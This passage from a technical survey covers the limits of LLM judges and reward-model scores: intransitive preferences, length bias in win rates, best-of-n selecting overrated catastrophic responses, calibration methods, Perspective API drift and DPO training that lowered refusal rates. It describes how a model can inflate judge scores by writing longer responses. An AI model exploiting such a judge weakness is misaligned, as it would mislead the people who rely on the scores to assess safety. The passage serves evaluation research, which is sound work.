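Using a model as the judge adds further inconsistencies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. They had the judge compare 20 models with each other and showed it every pair in both orders.

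When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models on a single instruction, its preferences violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases if the models differed clearly in strength and in 8.5% if they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of how close the models were. The order in which GPT-3.5 Turbo saw the responses affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of instructions.

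The average win rates contained no cycles, but they didn't fit a single Elo scale exactly. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Elo, GPT-4 Turbo should then also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The gap equals 33 Elo points, about as much as run B's lead over run A. Some of it may come from averaging over different kinds of instruction rather than from the judge.

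Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of the positions on average. Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to all the comparisons together gave a ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. With length control, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. However, this method requires many comparisons, because each new model has to be compared with every other one. Choosing only opponents rated close to the new model's current rating required fewer comparisons and worked almost as well.

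Newer judges still differ a good deal in how often their preferences form a full cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports such cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) say they think such figures make judges look worse than they are. They had six small judge models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. If a judge changed its verdict when the order of a pair was swapped, they counted the pair as a tie. They found no full cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In most violations of transitivity, the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. This is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and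 C are too small to notice, but the difference between A and C is large enough.

How often a judge violated transitivity was also a weak predictor of its ranking accuracy. When the order of the texts changed, one version of Gemma 3 reversed its verdict on 78% of the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4 nano reversed only 22%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart best predicted ranking accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90, although this rests on only 12 data points.

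This is reassuring for a leaderboard that runs from weak models to strong ones, but less so for two neighbouring checkpoints of one run, whose responses are mostly close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that pairs of responses close in quality matter more when the models are similar.

### Length-controlled win rates

A judge can also be consistent but biased. Judges on AlpacaEval prefer long responses, and a model can change its win rate by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared their responses with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. The table gives raw win rates, with length-controlled rates in brackets.

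| Added request | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% (41.9%) | 9.4% (21.6%) | 9.2% (18.2%) |
| None | 50.0% (50.0%) | 15.8% (30.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) |
| Give detail | 64.3% (51.6%) | 23.2% (33.8%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 50% to 64.3%, a gain of about 100 Elo points with no change in the weights. A training run that makes responses longer can produce the same apparent progress.

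The corrected figures come from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$,

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is. The other letters are fitted constants. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so that a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been with responses of equal length. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (bootstrap $p=0.07$).

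The baseline affects this estimate in two ways, because it is the opponent and also sets the length at which responses are compared. If a model rarely writes responses of that length, the estimate is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs some short and some long responses from every model and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. The correction is therefore least reliable for a run that has learned to write only long responses, which is also where it is most needed. Length can also reflect real differences in quality. GPT-4 Turbo's concise responses, for example, may have left out things that users wanted, and the regression can't separate that from the judge's preference for longer responses.

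### Ranks from a few samples

In practice, quantile scores are estimates from a limited number of reference responses per prompt. With 30 reference responses, a response whose true quantile is 0.99 has a 74% chance ($0.99^{30}$) of outranking all of them. It then gets the same score as a response better than anything the reference policy ever generates.

Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error. With $K$ reference responses and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every estimated quantile for a prompt is within

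$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of its true value. At 95% probability this is 0.25 for 30 responses and 0.14 for the 100 that they used. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take more than 18,000.

Errors in the estimated quantiles matter much less in an average over many prompts. For any given response, the estimated quantile is right on average, so even one reference response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate. But applying a nonlinear function to the estimated quantile can introduce bias. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) apply such a function in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* to train for the best of $k$ samples instead of a single one. With $k=4$, $\beta=0.1$ and 30 reference responses, a true quantile of 0.5 gives a transformed reward that is too high by 0.7% of its range on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6%. At a true quantile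 of 0.9, the bias is 4.4% and the standard deviation 18%. Training reuses the same 30 responses throughout, so the error on a prompt doesn't average out across updates.

The number of reference responses needed depends on which responses are being ranked. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* used between 1 and 20 in its experiments. When the training responses came from the reference policy, more reference responses gave better results. When they came from a stronger model, one to three were enough, because those responses scored above nearly everything the reference policy wrote. Similarly, during evaluation, once a policy beats the reference almost every time, its quantile scores are all close to 1 and can't show whether the next checkpoint is better.

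### How much better, and how bad

Suppose a new model's responses are slightly better than the old model's on 90% of prompts and disastrous on the other 10%. A judge that always picks the better response gives it a win rate of 90%. A second model that is slightly better on 90% of prompts and slightly worse on the rest also gets 90%. This is the most serious weakness of order-based scores for safety, because the harm depends on how large the losses are.

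Disagreement among raters preserves a little information about the size of the differences. If raters prefer the slightly better responses 55% of the time and the disastrous ones 1% of the time, the first model's win rate is 49.6%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities, a variant that Zhang and Ranganath allow, counts the disasters more heavily and gives −0.28, a clear loss. But preference probabilities measure how much raters agree, and raters can agree as completely about a spelling mistake as about a dangerous dose.

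Zhang and Ranganath still hold that preference learning should be evaluated by win rate, because the training data contain only comparisons. They object that an evaluation inconsistent with the raters' preferences could give a high score to a model that writes only rejected responses. They recommend using win rates to choose checkpoints in DPO and related methods. This is a strong argument about what comparisons can support, but it doesn't establish that comparisons are enough for a decision about safety, for which a developer can also collect other data, such as counts of harmful responses.

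Whether a method is optimal can depend on the measure. Earlier theoretical work on best-of-$n$ measured the expected true reward and found the method suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a true numerical reward is artificial when people only compare responses. They instead measure the method by its win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-$n$ is optimal if $n$ is well chosen. If $n$ is too large, it still picks responses that the reward model overrates, and Sriraman and Block propose a variant that prevents this.

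They also prove that a small ordering error doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward. Suppose, for example, that one in every 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is catastrophic, and the reward model ranks these responses highest but orders all others correctly. It misorders only 0.2% of pairs. The table shows the true win rate of best-of-$n$ against a single sample.

| Samples | True win rate | Chance of a catastrophic response |
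|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |

A developer who chose $n$ by win rate would pick about 32 samples, which gives a win rate of nearly 94% but about 30 times as many catastrophic responses as before. From 16 to 64 samples, the win rate hardly changes, but catastrophic responses become four times as common.

Rank-based training can at least put more weight on poor responses. To protect against users who retry until they get a harmful response, Balashankar and colleagues trained on $-e^{-10q}$ instead of the quantile score $q$, which rewards improvements near the bottom of the ranking far more than improvements near the top. This raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method when the judge compared the worst of several responses from each model. But the ranking is still relative to each prompt,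 so the lowest-ranked response to a harmless question, which may only be a little rude, gets the same quantile score as the most dangerous answer to a question about poisons.

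## Can calibration put scores on a common scale?

Ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. Calibration keeps that information and is meant to express it in units that mean the same thing for every reward model. Researchers use the word for several procedures, each of which fixes a different problem. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary scale, an arbitrary shift on each prompt, and a zero that doesn't mark any particular level of quality.

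| Procedure | Scale | Prompt shift | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a slope to rater agreement | Fixes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Subtract the score of a reference response | Leaves it | Removes it | Sets it at the reference |
| Train on absolute grades | Fixes it to the grades | Removes it if raters grade consistently | Fixes it to the grades |
| Tie implicit rewards to a target | Fixes it to the target | Removes it on the training pairs | Sets it by convention if only comparisons exist |
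| Subtract an estimated length effect | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

### Fitting a slope to rater agreement

Suppose raters agree with two reward models 73% of the time, the first when its margin is 2 and the second when its margin is 10. The log-odds of 73% are 1, so the first model needs a slope of 0.5 and the second a slope of 0.1. After multiplying each model's scores by its slope, a margin of 1 means 73% agreement for both models.

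To find the slope, a developer freezes the reward model, collects fresh comparisons and chooses the $a$ that makes the raters' choices most likely under $\sigma\big(a\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$. This is a special case of Platt scaling, a standard way to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities, which fits an intercept as well:

$$p=\sigma(a\,s+b).$$

If $s$ is the margin between two responses in random order, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the margin and must change a predicted probability of 73% to 27%. But $b$ matters a great deal when $s$ is the score of a single response and the label records whether that response is acceptable, because $b$ then determines which score corresponds to a 50% probability of being acceptable.

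The slopes also put KL coefficients in common units. A coefficient of 1 is a penalty of 0.5 log-odds per nat with the first reward model and 0.1 with the second.

Both slopes have to come from the same raters and the same comparisons, since raters who disagree more will produce smaller slopes. A slope may also be small because the model's units are small, so that a 10-point difference means little, or because the model is often wrong. For example, a reward model that scores at random gets a slope of about zero. Shrinking an unreliable model's scores better predicts what raters will choose, but it doesn't improve the model's ranking of responses.

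### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\,\big|.$$

For example, a model might predict 90% on 600 pairs and be right on 80% of them, and predict 60% on another 400 and be right on 65%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

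A low ECE doesn't show that a model is informative. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that always predicting the overall average gives an ECE of zero. They prefer measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. If half of all answers are correct, a judge that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A judge that predicts 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09.

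Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. A model might predict 70% agreement on all pairs, but raters agree on 90% of recipe pairs and 50% of medical pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, the model looks perfectly calibrated, but it would be badly overconfident in a run that trains mostly on medical questions.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model must pick the one correct response out of four. They turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best response and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten bins. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this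 is because quality varies by degrees in the first two categories, whereas one small mistake can ruin an answer in the other two.

These results use scores as the developers released them, without a fitted slope, so a model could do badly just because its units were too large or too small. The formula in the paper's appendix is also a problem, because it divides each raw score by the sum of the four instead of exponentiating the scores first. If ECE was calculated that way, adding 10 to all of a model's scores would change its ECE. The broad correlation is more believable than any one model's place in the ranking.

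A slope that works for pairs may also fail for choices among more than two options. Thies and colleagues tested a method trained on pairs, using data on film ratings and political preferences. It predicted pairwise choices well, but the probabilities they built from its predictions for longer rankings were poorly calibrated. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses should therefore check calibration on that task too.

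### Anchoring the zero

A fitted slope can't make scores comparable across prompts, because each prompt's shift cancels in the margin between two responses' scores and so doesn't affect the fit. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the shift. In the recipe and medical example, if the worse answer to each prompt is the reference, both models' scores become 0 for the worse answers and 2 for the better ones.

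Subtracting one constant for the whole dataset is a weaker correction. In its 2020 work on summarization, OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the dataset's human-written summaries scored zero on average. If we do the same in the example, using the worse answers as references, model 1 scores the better medical answer at 1.5 and model 2 scores it at −5.5. The two models' averages now match over this mixture of questions, but their scores on each question still differ.

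Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, turned the anchored score into a training reward:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{anchor}})\big).$$

They define a good response as one that raters would prefer to the reference response, $y_{\text{anchor}}$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, $u$ is the log-probability that $y$ is good. They want a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so $u$ has to be the log-probability of being good. The subtraction must come before the logistic function, because a nonlinear function of an unanchored score depends on the arbitrary shift. For example, when Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function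 directly to the scores of a popular 8-billion-parameter reward model, the result was 0.90 for answers that were right 47% of the time.

On the transformed scale, a response that ties with the reference gets −0.69, and no response can score above 0. Gains therefore count for less once a response is clearly better than the reference. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01.

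The transformation also changes the result of adding several rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 99% of the time on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, so training rewards them equally. The transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the balanced response gets the higher reward. This sum assumes that the two judgements are independent given the response, as Wang and colleagues state. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, transformed rewards gave larger joint improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness than raw rewards at every KL divergence.

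The meaning of zero depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that", which any developer can reuse in another run. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used them to estimate the 85th percentile of its scores, so two runs with different starting models would have different zeros. Even with a shared reference, an error in the reference's score shifts every score on that prompt by the same amount, so averaging over several references is safer.

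Anchoring doesn't change the scale of the scores, but multiplying by a slope $a$ can correct for differences in scale. The quantity $\sigma\big(a\,(r-r_{\text{anchor}})\big)$ predicts how often raters will prefer a response to the reference. For the two models with slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, the predicted rate is 88% for a response 4 points above the reference under the first model and for one 20 points above it under the second.

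### Training on absolute grades

Raters can also grade each response by itself. A reward model trained to predict these grades uses the same scale and zero point, so a score of 3 out of 5 should mean the same on a recipe question as on a medical one. But grades can be too coarse to capture some differences between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators graded two responses to each prompt and then compared them. When both responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

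The same study trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on both kinds of label for the same responses. On RewardBench, where the model has to pick the better of two responses, the model trained on helpfulness grades scored 93.0 and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. Weighting the comparisons by how strongly annotators preferred one response raised the Bradley-Terry score to 92.7. Training the grade-trained model further on weighted comparisons gave the highest score, 93.7. But nothing in that second stage keeps the scores on the original grading scale, so a developer who wants absolute scores would have to calibrate them again.

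*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on both comparisons and a few broad grades. The model assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, and the score is the probability-weighted average. Training on comparisons alone pushes the preferred response's rating above the other's but doesn't determine where either falls on the scale. The researchers therefore labelled responses as bad, normal or good and tied these labels to ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) for these three grades was 26.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the labels added. The model trained with labels also mostly rated 100 hand-picked good responses between 7 and 9 and 100 bad ones between 1 and 3.

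Users provide a cheaper source of grades. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used the next message in real chatbot conversations as a sign of how the user had received the previous response. A language model sorted these reactions into four grades, from rejection to satisfaction, and discarded the unclear ones, leaving 186,000 examples. For a response with grade $y$, the reward model predicts the chance that the grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the score is the expected grade:

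$$R=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3).$$

Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the margins on half of a benchmark and measured an ECE of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and keeping only those raised accuracy to 87%. The 2.8% isn't comparable with the 5.2% above, because it is for predictions of which of two responses is better, while the 5.2% is for predictions of a single response's grade.

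A more direct test of the zero point used 948 responses to different prompts, some received well by users and others badly. It measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received response to another prompt. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons, but the test favours it because the same labelling procedure produced both its training data and the test data.

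Absolute grades also reflect what the graders wanted. Users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases. Without that correction, which changed fewer than one label in 300, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A zero point based on user satisfaction can therefore be a poor one for judging safety.

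### Tying implicit rewards to a target

DPO fits only the margin between two implicit rewards, which lets both of them fall. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, tried to prevent this by giving each one a target. They call an implicit reward calibrated if the log-ratio $\rho=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ for every response in the data, where $r$ is the true reward. When only comparisons are available, they set $r$ to ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one. The loss is then

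$$-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The results come from an older generation of models, but they clearly improved on DPO. The table shows benchmark scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Before training | DPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 3.2 | 10.5 | 21.7 |
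| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

In other experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 57.6% to 59.4% on summaries and from 59.4% to 64.6% in dialogue. The implicit reward of preferred responses stayed positive, whereas it fell below zero under DPO. All training used fixed datasets.

But better training doesn't make the rewards comparable between runs. The target omits the term $\beta\log Z$, so a policy may be unable to reach it. In the three-response example with a coefficient of 1, giving every response a log-ratio equal to its reward would require probabilities of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79 instead of 1. With the ±½ convention and a coefficient of 0.1, every preferred response would have to become $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable, which is possible only if such responses made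 up less than 0.7% of what the reference policy wrote.

When training reaches the targets, the implicit rewards are ½ and −½ in every run. A run whose raters chose between an excellent response and a dangerous one would log the same values as a run whose raters chose between two spellings. The scale and the zero match because the developer chose them, and the logged rewards don't measure how good the responses are.

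### Correcting for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use "calibration" to mean removing a bias. They assume that a score is the sum of the true reward and a bonus that depends only on the response's length. They estimate the bonus at each length by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many responses, giving the most weight to responses of similar length, and then subtract the bonus from each score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor and needs no new labels.

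Across 33 reward models, the average correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell in magnitude from 0.293 to 0.023. Combining the method with a simple length penalty raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. When Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates rose by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 8B model and 7 points for a Gemma 2 9B model.

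The simple penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank chatbots, this penalty helped in most cases, had no effect with one reward model and made another worse. The scale matters because 0.001 points is a heavy penalty in one model's units and a negligible one in another's. The fitted curve adapts to each model's units but doesn't convert them to a common scale.

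The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average, which is false for many tasks. It can also wrongly attribute the score shift between prompts to length. Suppose recipe answers are long and medical answers are short. Model 2 scores recipe answers 15 points higher, so a curve fitted to all its scores would show a 15-point bonus for length even if length made no difference on either question. Subtracting each prompt's average score before fitting the curve would avoid this. The same problem may help explain why the length correction Lamparth and colleagues tested removed the correlation across all prompts but not within them.

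### Calibration when the policy changes

A calibration fitted to one set of responses may not hold once training changes the responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how much this matters by recording whether each answer a policy wrote during training was actually correct. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, read a mathematics problem and an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling with $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$, which turns a raw 50% into 36% and 90% into 85%. They fitted the scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training. They didn't rescale rewards within a batch, so each reward remained a probability.

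The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on these rewards for 100 steps. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. The rewards had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 over 25,600 answers. The mean reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout training, so it tracked real progress. A second judge, built from the same base model but using next-token probabilities as its scores, had an ECE of 0.141 after the same kind of fit. The experiment used only one seed, and the researchers were testing their own product, but few other studies have checked a reward's calibration during training.

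The calibration failed in a second experiment, in which the policy trained only on problems it usually got wrong. The mean predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The judge still gave the right answer a higher score in 89% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

A change in the share of correct answers can cause this even if the judge still separates right from wrong answers equally well. In the data used for the fit, 36% of answers were correct, which is log-odds of −0.58. With 17% correct, the log-odds are −1.59. If the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same, every prediction should fall by 1.01 in log-odds. Without that correction, an answer that scores 50% will be right only 27% of the time. As a policy improves, the scores become too low instead, which may be why the rewards in the first experiment were slightly too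 low.

Another test is whether the fit carries over to new subjects. The table shows the ECE on four kinds of question before and after applying the fit from mathematics.

| Subject | Calibrated judge: before, after | Next-token judge: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096, 0.074 | 0.094, 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086, 0.075 | 0.199, 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118, 0.088 | 0.100, 0.110 |
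| Code | 0.162, 0.142 | 0.211, 0.233 |

On every subject, the same fit helped one judge and hurt the other. Even for the better judge, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 before the fit were correct. A new fit with 100 labelled programs lowered that judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

To test calibration on a later checkpoint, a developer can sample new responses from it, have people label them without seeing the scores, and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency. With 400 labels, the standard error of the frequency is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap of 5 points or more. Estimating expected calibration error (ECE) takes many more labels. With 100 labels spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated predictions would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. Medical or otherwise dangerous prompts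 need a separate set of labels, because errors on them can cancel out errors on other prompts in the overall average.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the developer can re-estimate the slope from the same labels. If the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between two checkpoints, a margin of 2 means 60% agreement instead of 73%, and the developer can correct for that. A slope at or below zero is a different problem. In the run by Raychev and colleagues where the judge's rating rose while the gold rating fell, no positive slope could have reconciled the two, because the judge ranked the checkpoints in the wrong order.

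## When have score comparisons misled judgements about safety?

The strongest evidence that score comparisons mislead people comes from published rankings that changed when someone scored the same text again. Experiments are weaker evidence, but they can show that a developer who trusted a score would have made a mistake. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the judge ranked two checkpoints in the wrong order, but nobody drew the wrong conclusion because the researchers had a gold evaluator to check it against, which most developers don't have. Constructed examples are the weakest evidence because they show only that a mistake is possible.

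### A toxicity scorer that changed without notice

Perspective API, a free online service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, uses a learned model to give a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. People compare scores from different dates as if they came from the same model, but they often didn't, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Perspective's safety score rates how rude or disrespectful a text is rather than which of two responses people prefer, but the same mistake can occur with preference rewards because they also come from a learned model.

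Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had chosen equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale in 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023.

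| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | About 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | About 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | About 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

Each sentence in the dataset is split into a prompt and a continuation, and a prompt counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. According to the paper, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but the counts in its table (21,744 and 11,676) give 46%.

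Between the 2020 and 2023 scores, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. A change of scale can't explain this, because if the new score were an increasing function of the old one, every prompt that crossed the threshold would have crossed in the same direction. The retraining therefore also changed how the texts rank, and no formula can convert a 2020 score into a 2023 score. To compare old and new results, researchers have to score the old text again.

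HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time, kept each model's toxicity score from the date the model joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved responses in April 2023, the share of responses scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank.

| Model | Share of toxic responses: published, rescored | Rank: published, rescored (1 is least toxic) |
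|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107, 0.090 | 35, 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104, 0.095 | 32, 27 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096, 0.096 | 30, 32 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101, 0.101 | 31, 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093, 0.095 | 26, 31 |

Two of these models dropped in the ranking even though their scores stayed the same. The benchmark had been running for only about six months. The mistakes were mostly in the order of the more toxic models. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone who used HELM to pick the safest model would probably have made a similar choice with the rescored data.

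Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem, because papers often copied the scores of competing methods from earlier publications. One method, UDDIA, had a published score of 33.2% for the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%. A new method no better than UDDIA would have appeared to cut toxicity by almost 10 points if its fresh score had been compared with UDDIA's published one. The prompts need rescoring too, because benchmarks report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the 2020 labels put many prompts in the toxic group that the scorer's 2023 version considered mild. Models looked less toxic when only the continuations were rescored than when the prompts were rescored as well.

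*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in 29. A developer who uses the same scorer to filter the data and evaluate the finished model can't detect the scorer's mistakes from the model's scores. The review also cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This resembles the arbitrary shift between prompts in a reward model, and it makes scores from different mixes of languages hard to compare.

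According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers can't use this archive to score a new model's responses on the same scale or to check an old result whose text isn't included.

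A developer who keeps a copy of a reward model can always rescore old checkpoints with it, but may lose that option if the judge is hosted by another company. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change.

### Training for refusals that made refusals rarer

DPO can make a model less safe while its training loss improves. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO solely to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a small reward model broke ties. Training lowered the loss, but the models became less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

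| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A developer who chose between the original and trained models by DPO loss would have picked the less safe one.

Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the two responses' log-ratios. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the preferred response to 0.9 while leaving the other unchanged widens the margin by 0.8. Cutting the preferred response to 0.04 and the rejected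 one to 0.0001 widens it by 4.6. The second change gives a lower loss, although it makes the preferred response ten times less likely.

To see where the lost probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

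#### Why "Yes" can gain

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its internal state, and each possible next word has a list of numbers too. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the word's logit, the input to softmax. If only the internal state changes, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred word's numbers minus the rejected word's numbers.

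Suppose each list has one entry, which describes how negative a word is: −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, away from negative words in general. If it moves by −1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 60% | 10% |
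| Never (rejected) | −3 | 30% | 2% |
| Yes | +2 | 10% | 88% |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" at the start and is now more than five times as likely, so training has lowered the loss. With $\beta=0.1$, the logged margin would be 0.10 and the logged accuracy 100%. The only warning would be the preferred response's implicit reward of −0.18, but that reward can also be negative in a successful run.

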